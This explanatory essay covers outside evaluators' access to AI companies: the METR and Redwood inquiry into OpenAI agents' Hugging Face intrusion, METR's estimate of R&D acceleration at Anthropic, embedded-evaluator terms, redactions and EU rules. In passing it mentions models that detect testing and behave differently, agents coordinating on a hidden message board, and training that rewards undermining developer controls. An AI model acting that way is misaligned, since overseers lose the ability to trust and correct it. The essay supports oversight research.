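Access to a model's weights and activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) helps an assessor judge whether a poor result reflects a real limit, which queries alone leave open. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. An assessor can look for signs of this in the activations, and can also use the model's internals to search for inputs that defeat its safeguards, which is much more efficient than guessing. The methods for interpreting activations are still imperfect,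 so finding no such signs doesn't prove that the model behaved as it would outside a test. An assessor also can't determine from one model's activations what hundreds of copies will do once they can exchange messages.

An assessor can learn from documents and staff what else will be in the system when the company runs it, and whether something similar has already gone wrong. Testing the weights would not have revealed the message board that OpenAI's agents were using before the Hugging Face intrusion, but someone on one internal team could have mentioned it. An assessor can have this kind of access without being able to run the model, so the four levels don't always come in order.

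Companies used to offer outsiders mainly a nearly finished model to test shortly before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to check the company's safety claims and guard against blind spots. By September 2026, Apollo Research was arguing that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo called for outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

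### What outsiders found when they got in

METR and Redwood Research investigated that incident at OpenAI in August. They had planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. The transcripts were evidence of the agents' motives, which an outsider could not have learned from Hugging Face's damaged servers. If the researchers had left after two days, they would have had less evidence for their report and might have reached different conclusions.

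Assessors can find a weak argument just by reading documents. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI automating research, and found that the report did not adequately support its claim. METR then updated its review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make. It also had evidence from an earlier review, including five passages that the public had not seen, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

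The surprise at Anthropic came from a longer visit, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, by METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the pace has doubled, an ability that was two years away on the old trend will arrive in one year.

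Part of the evidence came from models that outsiders could not use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that people who looked only at public models could make a case that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos, but that the internal models rule this out. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

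The private evidence reduced the uncertainty but did not remove it. When METR included models from all developers in the calculation, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to combine it.

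Anthropic's private estimate of its employees' productivity would have misled a forecaster who saw nothing else. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That can be consistent with work overall going only twice as fast. If AI does 55% of the work 12 times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the total time falls to 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half. The employees may also have overestimated their gains, which is easy to do.

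In a separate assessment of Anthropic's August risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. So an outsider with access to the private report was somewhat more concerned than the company.

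### Why companies withhold the evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about acceleration. Readers can see those conclusions and a list of what is missing, but they can't repeat the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his explanation that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

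Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that some safety information could help malicious people. According to Reuters' sources, both companies worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival. These are serious reasons. If fast progress is dangerous, publishing ways to speed it up adds to the danger, and a list of ways to defeat a safeguard helps anyone who wants to defeat it.

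Companies often have both safety and commercial reasons to redact the same information, so a reader can't tell which reason led to a given redaction. According to Reuters' sources, the facts a company guards most closely can be the ones that bear on a model's risk. It helps if the evaluator states whether the missing evidence changed its conclusions, which METR had the right to do.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

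In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. But Reuters' sources say that both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, and that Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October in talks with some evaluators. Anthropic says this account does not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI says it did not seek to approve the full text of reports.

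Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary a good deal:

| Evaluator | People and time | What they can examine | What the company can keep out of print |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers | Internal tools close to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
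| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six researchers for four months | Code, data, training results and unfinished models relevant to agreed questions | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected safety tests | Non-public information, and every result about internal-only models |

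UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that the researchers have company laptops and desks, and that Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Others, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce, one of the evaluators, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told reporters that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports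 OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff OpenAI has not already approved.

The missing Slack messages could matter because an assessor who could read them before the Hugging Face intrusion might have noticed that one OpenAI team had not learned what another knew about the message board. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes a condition on Apollo Research's conversations with staff. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

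Under the restriction on internal-only models, Transluce would publish nothing about such a model whether or not it found a danger, so a forecaster can't treat the lack of published findings as evidence either way. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will get the full report, which might still lead OpenAI to act.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions the pilot will study: whether training rewards a model for undermining its developer's controls, whether tests can provoke this behavior, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether OpenAI could detect it in a model's reasoning. These questions concern what models try to do, and they don't cover what someone outside the company could build from a released model and a few public tools.

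### Laws that can compel an answer

All these arrangements are voluntary. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September commits them to independent evaluation but doesn't specify how evaluators should conduct it.

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers. The Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to check that it is obeying the law. If that information is insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other means. Since August 2026, it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on developers that refuse.

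But the Commission has to keep trade secrets confidential, so an independent forecaster may never see what it learns. The Act also applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, which makes it less useful for a model that stays inside an American laboratory.

Illinois has opted for an audit law. Its value to a forecaster depends on what the auditors are allowed to examine. If they only check whether a company has followed its own safety framework, they will learn little about combinations of capabilities that the framework does not cover.

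### Blind spots inside, pressure outside

Company staff have more facts, but they also have a stake in the answer. As METR finished its assessment, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, a sale that Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says could be the largest of its kind ever. Such incentives could bias staff in either direction, since investors may like to hear that progress is fast, while regulators and customers may like to hear that the risk is low.

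Staff also mainly see their own systems. None of the Zhuhai hacker's suppliers saw the whole combination, and developers don't necessarily foresee what strangers will make. An outsider who follows hackers' forums and GitHub may well know more about combinations of public parts than a researcher who spends every day on the next model.

Outside evaluators, by contrast, have to worry that the company may not invite them back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report on the Hugging Face incident after OpenAI commented on it. They say that, apart from the redactions they disclosed, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also say that the risk of deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious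 incidents affected how they drafted and redacted the report.

Money can add to the pressure. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that an open letter from evaluators argues against this kind of outside business. METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies they assess, but they accept computing resources, which are worth far less to them than the access itself. METR's *Featured Research* discloses that METR accepts these resources.

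METR's findings at Anthropic show that an evaluator can publish unwelcome conclusions about a company it depends on for access. METR wrote that a threshold might already have been crossed and that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence. But outsiders cannot see how often evaluators soften a sentence or drop a question to keep that access.
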